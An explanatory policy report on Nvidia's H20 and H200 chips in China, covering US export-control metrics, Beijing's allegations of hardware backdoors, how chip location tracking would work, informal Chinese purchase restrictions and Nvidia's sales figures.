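# China's response to Nvidia's H20 chip: security accusations, discouraged purchases and domestic substitutes

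## What was the H20, and why did Washington want China to buy it?

The H20 is an artificial-intelligence chip that the American company Nvidia designed for customers in China. Nvidia restricted its computing speed to keep it below the limits that the United States set on chip exports in October 2023. The US government blocked the H20 in April 2025 and let Nvidia sell it again in July, partly because it reasoned that Chinese companies that buy American chips will stay dependent on American technology. Within weeks, Chinese officials were telling companies to avoid it. They later held back purchases of the H200 too, a much more powerful Nvidia chip that Washington had by then let approved Chinese customers buy.

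### How the H20 fits under the export limits

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, and running one consists mostly of multiplying grids of numbers. Graphics processors suit this work because they perform many multiplications at once (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). A processor for this kind of arithmetic is called an AI accelerator, or AI chip. These chips are used for training, which builds a model by adjusting its weights over huge amounts of data, usually on thousands of linked chips, and for inference, which runs the finished model to produce answers. The weights sit beside the processor in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips with a very wide connection to the processor.

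The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need a government licence to export. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a "presumption of denial" for applications to send the controlled chips to China, meaning that officials refuse them by default. The stated aim was to slow China's military modernisation.

An earlier set of controls, from October 2022, had caught a chip only if it was fast at arithmetic and also fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic and slowed the links. The 2023 rule dropped the test of link speed and judged chips by arithmetic alone. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

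TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

The legal definition of total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security reprinted in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations and uses the chip's highest score across number formats. It excludes the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros in the data. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under full export control, and a lower tier starts at 2,400.

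The H20 performs about 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 (148 × 16). Its 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers give the same result. That is less than half the main limit, but only 32 points below the lower tier's threshold. The rule also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP above 1,600 falls into the lower tier if its density reaches 3.2. *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (TweakTown, 2024) gives the H20's density as 2.9. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), the first detailed account of the chip, described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures.

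The H100, a leading Nvidia chip of the same generation that the rules keep out of China, has about 6.7 times the H20's calculating power. Its datasheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but Nvidia includes the zero-skipping trick in that number. Without it, the figure is about 989 trillion, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800.

### Why a slow chip with fast memory suits inference

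Nvidia reduced the H20's computing power but not its memory, because the 2023 US export limits did not restrict memory speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory running at 4.0 terabytes per second.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip typically has to read the model's weights from memory again. If a model has 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, and uses all of them for every token, the chip must read 70 gigabytes per token. At the H20's 4,000 gigabytes per second, that takes 17.5 milliseconds, so the chip can produce at most about 57 tokens per second for a single user. Each token requires two operations per weight, or 140 billion in total. At 57 tokens per second, that is about 8 trillion operations per second,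 less than 3% of what the H20 can do with 8-bit numbers. A chip with ten times the computing power and the same memory would therefore be no faster at this task.

Operators improve on this by serving many users at once, since one pass through the weights can produce a token for each user. On the same idealised figures, the H20's arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at around 37 simultaneous users, and with larger groups the H100's extra computing power starts to matter. The most quoted claim about the H20, that it is over 20% faster than the H100 at language-model inference, can therefore hold only for work limited by memory speed. Patel and colleagues published that claim before mass production began.

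For training, however, the H20 is a poor chip for its generation. McGuire explains in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that training needs both high computing power and high memory bandwidth.

### From ban to revenue share

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in *The H20 Problem* that by early 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had pending orders for about 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion, on top of roughly a million already in China. It urged BIS to stop the shipments.

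BIS had already acted. On 9 April 2025, the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed an export licence for China, according to NVIDIA's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors dated 15 April. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) or a combination of the two. The 2023 limits had not covered these features. The official reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Nellis and Freifeld) linked that worry to the chip's fast connections. Nvidia expected to write off up to $5.5 billion, but in May it reported a charge of $4.5 billion, in a quarter with $4.6 billion of H20 sales (NVIDIA, 2025).

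Washington reversed the policy three months later. In mid-July NVIDIA announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the U.S. government "has assured NVIDIA that licenses will be granted". Officials gave more than one reason. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the decision to Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets, but Beijing publicly indicated that the H20 was not part of any bilateral deal, according to a Bloomberg report that Advisor Perspectives carried.

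The first licences arrived in August, after Nvidia and its American competitor AMD had agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales in China. President Trump confirmed the arrangement on 11 August and said that he had first asked for 20%. Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025) called the deal "potentially unconstitutional" in its headline because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia, AMD Reach Deal to Give US a Cut* (2025) called it "legally questionable". The deal also gave Washington a direct financial interest in Chinese purchases, though the strategic case for them came first.

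### The dependence argument

Lutnick made that case on CNBC on 15 July. He said the United States was withholding its three best chips from China and selling it the "fourth one down". He said the aim was to stay "one step ahead of what they can build" so that the Chinese would keep buying, and to sell them enough that their developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", as Quartz quoted him. A technology stack is everything a developer builds on, from the chip to the software that runs on it.

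David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued the same day that the United States should take market share from the Chinese company Huawei, whose Ascend chips are the main domestic alternative. *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025) reported that Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and opposed selling China the newest ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a similar commercial case to reporters in Washington, saying that "every civil model should run best on the U.S. technology stack". *Nvidia, AMD to pay US 15% of AI chip sales to China* (Oelofse, 2025) reported that Huang had also called the export controls "a failure" because they were pushing Chinese companies towards local chips. Nvidia had billions of dollars in sales at stake, which is a reason to treat Huang's view with caution but does not refute it.

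For the plan to work, four things have to be true:

1. Chinese companies want the permitted chips.
2. Beijing lets them buy.
3. Each purchase costs Huawei a customer or a developer.
4. Washington can keep the permitted chip behind the best American one.

In July 2025 there was strong evidence of Chinese demand for the H20. Chinese companies had placed orders, and Biden administration officials had estimated that losing the chip would make inference on advanced models three to six times more expensive for those companies, Advisor Perspectives reported. Beijing's consent looked far less certain by the end of the month, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip.

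The claim about Huawei has two parts, one about customers and one about developers. The first depends on Huawei having chips to sell. A US official estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced chips that year. The H20 orders pending in April came to more than six times that number, so most of those H20s could not have displaced a Huawei chip. The claim about developers is stronger. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that much of Nvidia's success rests on CUDA, its programming software, and the libraries around it. A team that writes its code for CUDA has to rework much of it to move to another maker's chips. Administration officials also argued, according to Advisor Perspectives, that a smaller customer base would deprive Huawei of revenue and know-how, an effect that would show up over years.

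The H20, the chip Washington permitted, was far behind Nvidia's best chips on the US government's own measure, total processing performance (TPP). According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia's best chip of 2025 had 23.6 times the H20's TPP. But Nvidia had designed the H20 to score low on TPP, which doesn't account for memory speed.

### The objection that the H20 strengthens Chinese AI

Critics thought the administration was comparing the chip with the wrong thing. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), wrote to Lutnick on 18 July that the H20 should be compared with the chips China could make for itself in quantity. By that standard it was a large step up, especially in memory, and every unit sold would add computing power that China could not otherwise get. Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*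 that a group of Democratic senators made a similar complaint.

The second part of the objection is that inference is now also used in developing models. The Institute for Progress pointed out that developers use it to generate training data and to run reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Reasoning models also give better answers when they spend more computation on each question. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argued on these grounds that the United States should restrict China's inference capacity too. The Institute for Progress also argued that because manufacturing capacity limited Nvidia's output, each H20 took the place of a chip for an American or allied buyer.

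Supporters of the sales answered that the H20 is "a chip for deployment, not development", as Leicht put it in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*. They argued that a country that can import only H20s lacks the hardware to build a competitive frontier model. Leicht also argued that banning inference chips would suggest that the United States was targeting Chinese growth in general, whereas with earlier controls it had signaled that it wanted to stop China from building frontier AI.

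The reply is right about a single H20 but weaker when applied to a million of them. The Institute for Progress said the pending orders were more than six times the size of Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis and then the largest AI cluster in the world. That comparison overstates the point because it counts chips, and Colossus used the much faster H100. Measured in 16-bit arithmetic, 1.3 million H20s, divided among three companies, equal roughly 200,000 H100s, or about one Colossus. That is still a great deal of training capacity, although the H20's defenders said the chip was not for training.

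There was also some evidence that a Chinese company had already used H20s in this way. Tencent's published code for its model Hunyuan-Large mentions them, but only in instructions for fine-tuning, the adjustment of a model after its main training. The Institute for Progress calculated that a cluster of about 2,700 H20s would meet the US legal definition of a supercomputer, and that training Hunyuan-Large on a smaller cluster would have taken at least four months. It inferred that Tencent had probably built a larger one. Moolenaar's letter cites the same report but puts the threshold at about 4,550 chips, apparently because it uses a lower figure for the H20's speed on 32-bit numbers. The inference about Tencent's cluster is reasonable, but nobody in this exchange had documented that the cluster existed.

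The administration's arguments for the sales conflicted. Trump called the H20 "obsolete" in August and said that Huawei already offered comparable chips, but Lutnick's plan to make Chinese companies dependent on the H20 could work only if it was better than anything China could build. If Huawei could supply equal chips in quantity, the H20 would add little to Chinese AI, and Chinese companies would have little reason to depend on it. If they did need the H20 because Huawei could not supply enough equal chips, buying it would make them stronger, as critics objected.

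In a second letter for the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), on 25 August, Moolenaar endorsed the aim of keeping China reliant on American hardware but argued for limits on sales. He proposed that BIS permit only chips marginally better than the best that China makes at commercial scale, and hold China's total computing power to 10% of America's. Beijing had by then raised its security concerns in public, but Moolenaar did not think they would hinder this plan, because Chinese developers would have no viable alternative to American chips "for the foreseeable future".

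## What did Beijing say was wrong with the chip, and what supports the charge?

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in the H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to monitor, control or disable a device. Washington had let Nvidia sell the H20 again about two weeks earlier.

### What the regulator alleged

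Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the statement by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in full. The CAC said that serious security problems in Nvidia's computing chips had recently come to light. It added that US lawmakers had called for "tracking and location" features in exported advanced chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature. It required Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting materials, citing the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law.

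The CAC did not name the experts or describe any test of a chip. The German technology site heise online knew of no confirmation that such technologies were mature (*"Sophisticated" backdoors*, 2025). The CAC may have been referring to Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and trained physicist. Tang quotes Foster as saying in May that "we have the technical tools" to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands, but Foster did not say that Nvidia had put such tools in its chips.

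It is unclear whether the CAC said the H20 had a backdoor. Geopolitechs translates the key phrase as "security risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20 computing chips", which implies that both exist. MLex's *China's Internet regulator summons Nvidia amid security concerns over H20 chips* (2025) refers to "potential backdoors". The English report from the state news agency Xinhua, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), mentions security risks but not backdoors.

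### A summons is not a finding

Chinese regulators often call companies in for a compulsory talk, or *yuetan*. Each of the three laws lets officials do this when they find significant security risks, and order the company to fix the problem. According to Geopolitechs, the summons itself is not normally a penalty. If a company refuses to fix a security flaw in its product, the Cybersecurity Law allows a fine of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), a trivial sum for Nvidia. Some summonses lead to nothing further, and *For Nvidia* (Chen, 2025) gives the example of Walmart, which Chinese authorities had summoned that March.

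A cybersecurity review is much more serious than a summons. The CAC opened one into Micron, an American memory-chip maker, on 31 March 2023 and ruled on 21 May that the company had failed. Some operators of "critical information infrastructure", mainly government agencies and state-owned enterprises, then had to remove Micron's products from their supply chains. Private companies outside that category also became wary, and Micron's revenue in China suffered. The government needs approval from a higher body, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, to open such a review on its own initiative. The CAC had not announced a review when it summoned Nvidia, but Geopolitechs warned that the prospect of one could put off buyers.

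State media also demanded "convincing security proofs" in a 1 August commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?", as Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust* reported. Many outlets attributed it to the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, whose commentaries can signal the leadership's view. The commentary was official pressure, but it carried less authority than the headlines suggested. The China Media Project found that the newspaper had never printed it. Meng Fanzhe, one of the paper's commentary editors, had written it for the paper's account on the messaging app WeChat, in a chatty style and without the byline that marks an authoritative commentary.

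On 10 August, Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, called the H20 neither advanced, environmentally friendly nor safe, and said consumers could choose not to buy it, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips 'unsafe for China', says Chinese state media* (2025). By then the authorities had also sent companies notices discouraging use of the chip. The account's evidence for the security charge concerned American intentions rather than the H20 itself. It cited a 1992 American surveillance initiative and the tracking bill then before Congress, as Tech Edition's *Nvidia's H20 chip faces growing distrust in China amid alleged backdoors* (2025) reported.

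Beijing conflates three claims: that tracking and remote shutdown are technically possible, that American politicians want them, and that the H20 contains them. The evidence for each claim is very different.

### Can anyone track a chip or switch it off remotely?

Tracking is possible, at least roughly. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a method that uses the time a signal takes to travel. Each advanced AI chip holds a unique cryptographic key. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server times the round trip. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be:

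maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a chip is licensed for use in Singapore, and a server there receives the chip's signed reply 5 milliseconds after sending a request. The chip must be within about 500 kilometres of the server. If it were in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 38 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, because a congested or indirect connection also adds delay.

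Developers have built a rudimentary version of the method for the H100. It would probably also work on the H20, which belongs to the same generation. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip), plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The method works only after the chip is installed and connected to a network, so it would miss a diversion during shipping. An adversary could also route traffic over unusually fast lines to make a chip seem closer, or take over one of the servers.

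The CAC's word "mature" was therefore too strong in July 2025. More than a year later, Avellar and Grunewald still called the method novel, though they thought companies could implement it within about a year.

Industry statements conflict on whether chips can be tracked after sale. In May 2025 Huang said it was impossible, according to Asia Times. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

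The claim about remote shutdown has much less support. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 proposed ways to monitor or control AI hardware and rated enforcement built into the chip among the least mature. One published design would scatter about 10,000 tiny circuits across the chip, taking up less than 1% of an H100. Each circuit would block essential functions unless it received a valid licence. But Ansari cites one assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms, and another that estimated full development would take 18 months to four years.

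Those estimates are for controls that could withstand tampering by the chip's owner, and they draw only on public work. A secret firmware command that only halted the chip would be easier to build. Such controls are possible, but that does not mean the technology is mature, much less that Nvidia has used it.

### What American politicians asked for

The CAC was right that US lawmakers wanted advanced chips to be tracked. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and Foster and the Republican Bill Huizenga introduced it in the House. The bill would require exporters to fit advanced chips with mechanisms to detect smuggling. In its AI Action Plan, published in the week before the summons, the White House told officials to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" to ensure that advanced chips were not in "countries of concern", as quoted by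 Geopolitechs.

But these proposals were an odd reason to suspect the H20 in particular. They were meant to catch chips smuggled into China, and Nvidia was selling the H20 there legally, so checking which country the chip was in would only have confirmed that it was allowed to be there.

Neither the AI Action Plan's passage on location nor the Chip Security Act's anti-smuggling requirement amounted to remote shutdown. Some people in Washington did also want a shutdown capability. Nvidia complained in August 2025 that "some pundits and policymakers" were proposing kill switches. In November 2026 Foster announced plans for a bill under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate, and the licence would be verified before the chips could connect. That would come much closer to what the CAC feared, but Foster announced it more than a year after the summons.

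The Chip Security Act has changed since 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department a choice of methods, including periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, so the law might not require any tracking feature in the chip. The deadline for the first requirements has also moved from 180 days to one year after enactment.

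The committee's vote was unanimous. In July lawmakers moved to add the act and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, agreed to it on 3 December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). As of 4 December, the measure had not become law.

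American interest in tracking chips reportedly went beyond draft laws. A Hoover Institution (2025) news digest from that August listed a report that the United States was embedding trackers in AI chip shipments. But the report concerns devices placed in shipments, so it is not evidence that the H20 itself contains a backdoor.

### Is there a backdoor in the H20?

Nobody has publicly shown that the H20 has the security flaws Beijing alleged. The Cyberspace Administration of China gave no technical evidence when it summoned Nvidia, and it does not appear to have published any or announced an outcome since.

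Chinese commentators argued mainly that a backdoor was possible. The technology columnist Wang Xinxi, quoted in Asia Times, wrote that Nvidia "may have already added location-tracking functions" and that encrypted areas in its chips could hide a backdoor. Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, had said that someone could plant malicious code during manufacturing, packaging or testing. These are reasons to inspect a chip, but they apply to almost any complex foreign chip.

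Chinese investigators had about a million H20s in the country that they could inspect. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors and advised organisations to watch for abnormal network traffic. Such monitoring might have detected H20s that regularly reported their location. The lack of any published finding is therefore evidence against the charge, but only weak evidence, because a dormant switch might send nothing until someone used it and the authorities might keep their findings secret.

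Nvidia denied the charge on the day of the summons. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., gave a longer answer in early August in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Reber argued that a kill switch would be a "permanent flaw beyond user control" that hackers could exploit. The post's main example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read protected messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and the government's access undermined users' confidence.

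That is a good argument against building a kill switch, but it can't prove that Nvidia never built one. Nvidia has a strong commercial reason not to build one, because its sales would suffer everywhere if one were discovered. Chinascope's *China Questions NVIDIA H20 Chip Security as Trust Deficit Emerges* reports that the Chinese AI expert Guo Tao described the company's problem as one of "proving innocence," because outsiders cannot examine a closed chip design and a company's promises are not enough where national security is at stake.

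Reber also distinguished a hardware backdoor from optional software that the user controls. Nvidia has since made that distinction harder to maintain. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States, whose main business is renting out AI computing power, to use the software. According to Faisal, it can track processors for US government audits.

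This software shows that Nvidia can turn an optional tool into a condition of doing business. It does not show that the H20 had a hidden backdoor in 2025, because the software is disclosed and Nvidia announced it after the summons. Chen's sources close to the CAC said in 2025 that the regulator was concerned the United States might one day disable Nvidia chips in China remotely. The absence of a backdoor today would not settle that concern.

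### The problem for verifiable chips

American proposals to verify the location of chips gave Beijing a public reason to distrust the hardware. Geopolitechs considers these proposals the CAC's key reason for getting involved, though it may have had others. Chen read the summons mainly as a political signal to a domestic audience. A China Daily commentary, *US putting its old-generation chips on Chinese table* (2025), presented the H20 sales as an attempt to stop Huawei's Ascend chips.

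The suspicion matters beyond export controls because some researchers hope to use similar checks to monitor future international agreements on AI. Avellar and Grunewald rate timed location checks as "not invasive". The server sends an empty message, and measuring the delay does not require access to the owner's data or models. Avellar and Grunewald also argue that a check does not need to be impossible to evade if it makes smuggling more costly.

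Ansari considers worries about sovereignty one of the main threats to controlling AI through its hardware. Ansari proposes designing the hardware to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' equipment does, rather than trying to make tampering impossible. Some designers also recommend open-source security components, which a suspicious buyer could examine. This would partly answer Guo Tao's objection to closed designs, but the buyer would still need to confirm that the manufactured chip matched the published design, a difficulty Zhou Hongyi raised.

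A more basic difficulty is who would run the system. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, the chip maker sets up the servers and the US Commerce Department can request checks. That suits export enforcement, but Chinese buyers would have to trust an American company and the government that restricts their access to chips. For both countries to accept an agreement, they would probably need to share control of the servers and each be able to inspect the firmware.

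Officials could check the chips physically instead of changing them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest inspections, or asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. But people can cheat inspectors too. In a 2026 case, American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allegedly used non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers to replace machines that were already gone.

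## How did Chinese authorities hold down purchases, and how well did it work?

Chinese officials discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips mostly in private, through letters, meetings and case-by-case import approvals. Nearly everything known about these measures comes from reporters' unnamed sources. Their effect is easier to see because Nvidia must report its sales to investors.

### The August 2025 letters

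Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices over the previous few weeks discouraging use of the H20. The full version, carried by Advisor Perspectives, drew on more than half a dozen people familiar with Beijing's policy discussions. Neither the CAC nor the industry ministry responded to requests for comment.

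The letters were not an outright ban. In some of them, officials asked companies why they bought the H20 instead of a local chip, whether they needed to, and whether they had found any security problems in Nvidia's hardware. The last question suggests that officials were still looking for proof of the backdoors the CAC had summoned Nvidia about.

Trivium China's *Beijing pressures firms over Nvidia’s H20 chip* (2025), following American press reports, said the CAC had told more than a dozen technology companies at a meeting to halt their H20 purchases. If both accounts are right, the regulator went further in person than in its mild written advice.

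The written guidance most strongly discouraged state enterprises and private companies from using the H20 for government or national security work. Beijing had similarly kept Tesla cars and Apple phones out of certain institutions and locations over security concerns. Restrictions are easiest to justify in such places because a leak or a remote shutdown would do the most harm there. One person told Bloomberg that officials had begun to discuss extending the stricter guidance to other settings.

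Nvidia replied that the H20 was not meant for government infrastructure and that China "won't and never has relied on American chips for government operations". If that is true, the strictest part of the guidance cost Nvidia very little in sales, and any large loss had to come from commercial customers, whom the letters only discouraged from buying.

Similar advice had failed before. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that officials were urging companies to choose domestic chips over the H20, yet by early 2025 Chinese companies had more than a million H20s on order. Beijing also introduced energy-efficiency standards that the H20 does not meet.

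### What Nvidia sold

The table gives Nvidia's sales to China of the H20 and then of the H200, the stronger chip that Washington permitted in December 2025.

| Quarter ending | Chip | Sales to China | US licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | H20 | $4.6 billion | Licence needed from 9 April |
| July 2025 | H20 | None | First licences came in August |
| October 2025 | H20 | About $50 million | Some sales licensed |
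| January 2026 | H20 | About $10 million | Some sales licensed |
| April 2026 | H200 | No deliveries by May | First licence came in February |
| July 2026 | H200 | Under $1 billion | About ten approved buyers by May |
| October 2026 | Hopper chips, including the H200 | $2.4 billion | Licences still in force |

Washington had blocked the H20 for most of the quarter to July 2025 and had not yet issued a licence, so Beijing's pressure cannot explain why NVIDIA reported no H20 sales to China that quarter. Demand had been strong until then. NVIDIA said the April licence requirement had stopped it from shipping another $2.5 billion of H20s in the quarter to April.

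The quarter to October 2025 is the first fair test of China's efforts to hold down purchases. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia estimated in late August that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s to China that quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved. Nvidia sold about $50 million, or 2.5% of the low end of that range. According to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call, large orders didn't arrive because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

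The US government may have caused some of the shortfall. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in August that it had not published a regulation to implement the 15% revenue share. But Nvidia made some sales under its licences, so the missing regulation did not block sales entirely. Nvidia's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), put total H20 revenue under the August licences at about $60 million. Subtracting the October quarter leaves roughly $10 million for the three months to January 2026.

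The collapse fits the reports of pressure on commercial buyers, but the figures don't separate the effects of the letters, the reported meeting and the companies' own caution about a chip that either government might restrict again.

### Would Beijing accept a better chip?

In August 2025, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster dismissed the H20 as not advanced. If that was why Beijing rejected the chip, it should have welcomed the H200, which is far stronger because it combines the H100's processor with more and faster memory. Chinese alternatives had yet to match the H200's capabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report.

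President Trump announced in December 2025, after an October summit with Xi Jinping, that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing licence applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, subject to security and supply requirements, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The bureau had previously refused such applications by default.

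The US government's share rose to 25%, which it collects as a tariff. The tariff applies when Nvidia brings the chips, made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, into the United States before sending them on to China (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). A tax on imports avoids the constitutional objection to the 15% deal.

Sales started slowly, and at first Washington was partly responsible. It granted a licence for small amounts in February, and by May it had approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He was referring to Hong Kong as well as the mainland (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s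 H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

By then the main limits on purchases came from Chinese authorities. The technology publication The Information reported in July that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited quantities of H200s for training. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and they wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference.

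The first sizeable deliveries followed in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had to keep most of its American allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. Each company's August delivery was therefore about a tenth of the maximum allowance.

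These accounts of Chinese import approvals also rest largely on unnamed sources, but Nvidia confirmed in a quarterly filing that Chinese restrictions had left it unable to sell every H200 its US licences covered, as EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reported. Nvidia also took a $0.4 billion charge related to the H200 in the first half of its financial year. A company can face legal action for misleading its investors, so the filing is stronger evidence than an anonymous briefing.

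The H20's weakness was therefore not the main reason for Beijing's resistance, but it may have been a minor one. Nvidia sold far more in the quarter to October 2026 than it had sold of the H20 a year earlier, and officials were allowing in the H200 for training, which the H20 does poorly.

### Who owns the chips in Hong Kong?

On 6 November 2026, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The figure came from two unnamed people. Eleven days later, Nvidia reported that licensed sales to China of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, were $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October.

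The two numbers cannot be for the same chips, because $2.4 billion divided by 600,000 is $4,000 per chip, far below any plausible price. One of Reuters' sources said that at the end of October sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Even the earlier price works out to roughly 250,000 yuan ($35,000) per chip, including a share of the rest of the server.

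At $35,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 70,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $21 billion. Nvidia probably charges less than that for the chip alone. But even at $20,000 each, its sales for the quarter would amount to only 120,000 chips, a fifth of the reported stock. Sales in the previous quarter do not account for the rest, because EconoTimes reports that the H200 brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue then.

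A figure of 70,000 would fit the deliveries to the mainland fairly well, since Reuters' sources said that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Nvidia's $2.4 billion may therefore be mostly for chips that Beijing let in, with most of the Hong Kong stock still unsold.

Reuters did not say who owns that stock. It could belong to Nvidia, or to server makers or distributors holding it for approved buyers. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which could not supply the power to run them. That suggests particular Chinese companies have a claim on the chips, and 600,000 would equal the full American allowance of six companies. It does not show that they have paid. If they had bought directly from Nvidia, its reported China sales should have been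 several times larger.

The estimate of 600,000 may also be too high. Kessler had called shipments to Hong Kong and the mainland trivial in mid-July, so nearly all of the stock would have had to arrive in less than four months. Who owns the chips determines who is paying for Beijing's restrictions. Nvidia can try to sell them elsewhere if it still owns them, but if Chinese companies do, Beijing has tied up billions of dollars of those companies' money.

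### How much did the limits achieve?

Beijing kept official purchases low, but Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. Server prices tripled, which also suggests unmet demand, although American export controls restrict supply too. Sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for a server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington bars the company from selling to China.

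Companies could also use chips abroad. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) said that every leading Chinese AI model showed signs of having been trained on banned Blackwell chips, and a lawyer it cited thought this might have happened in data centres outside China. Import limits do little to reduce that kind of reliance on Nvidia.

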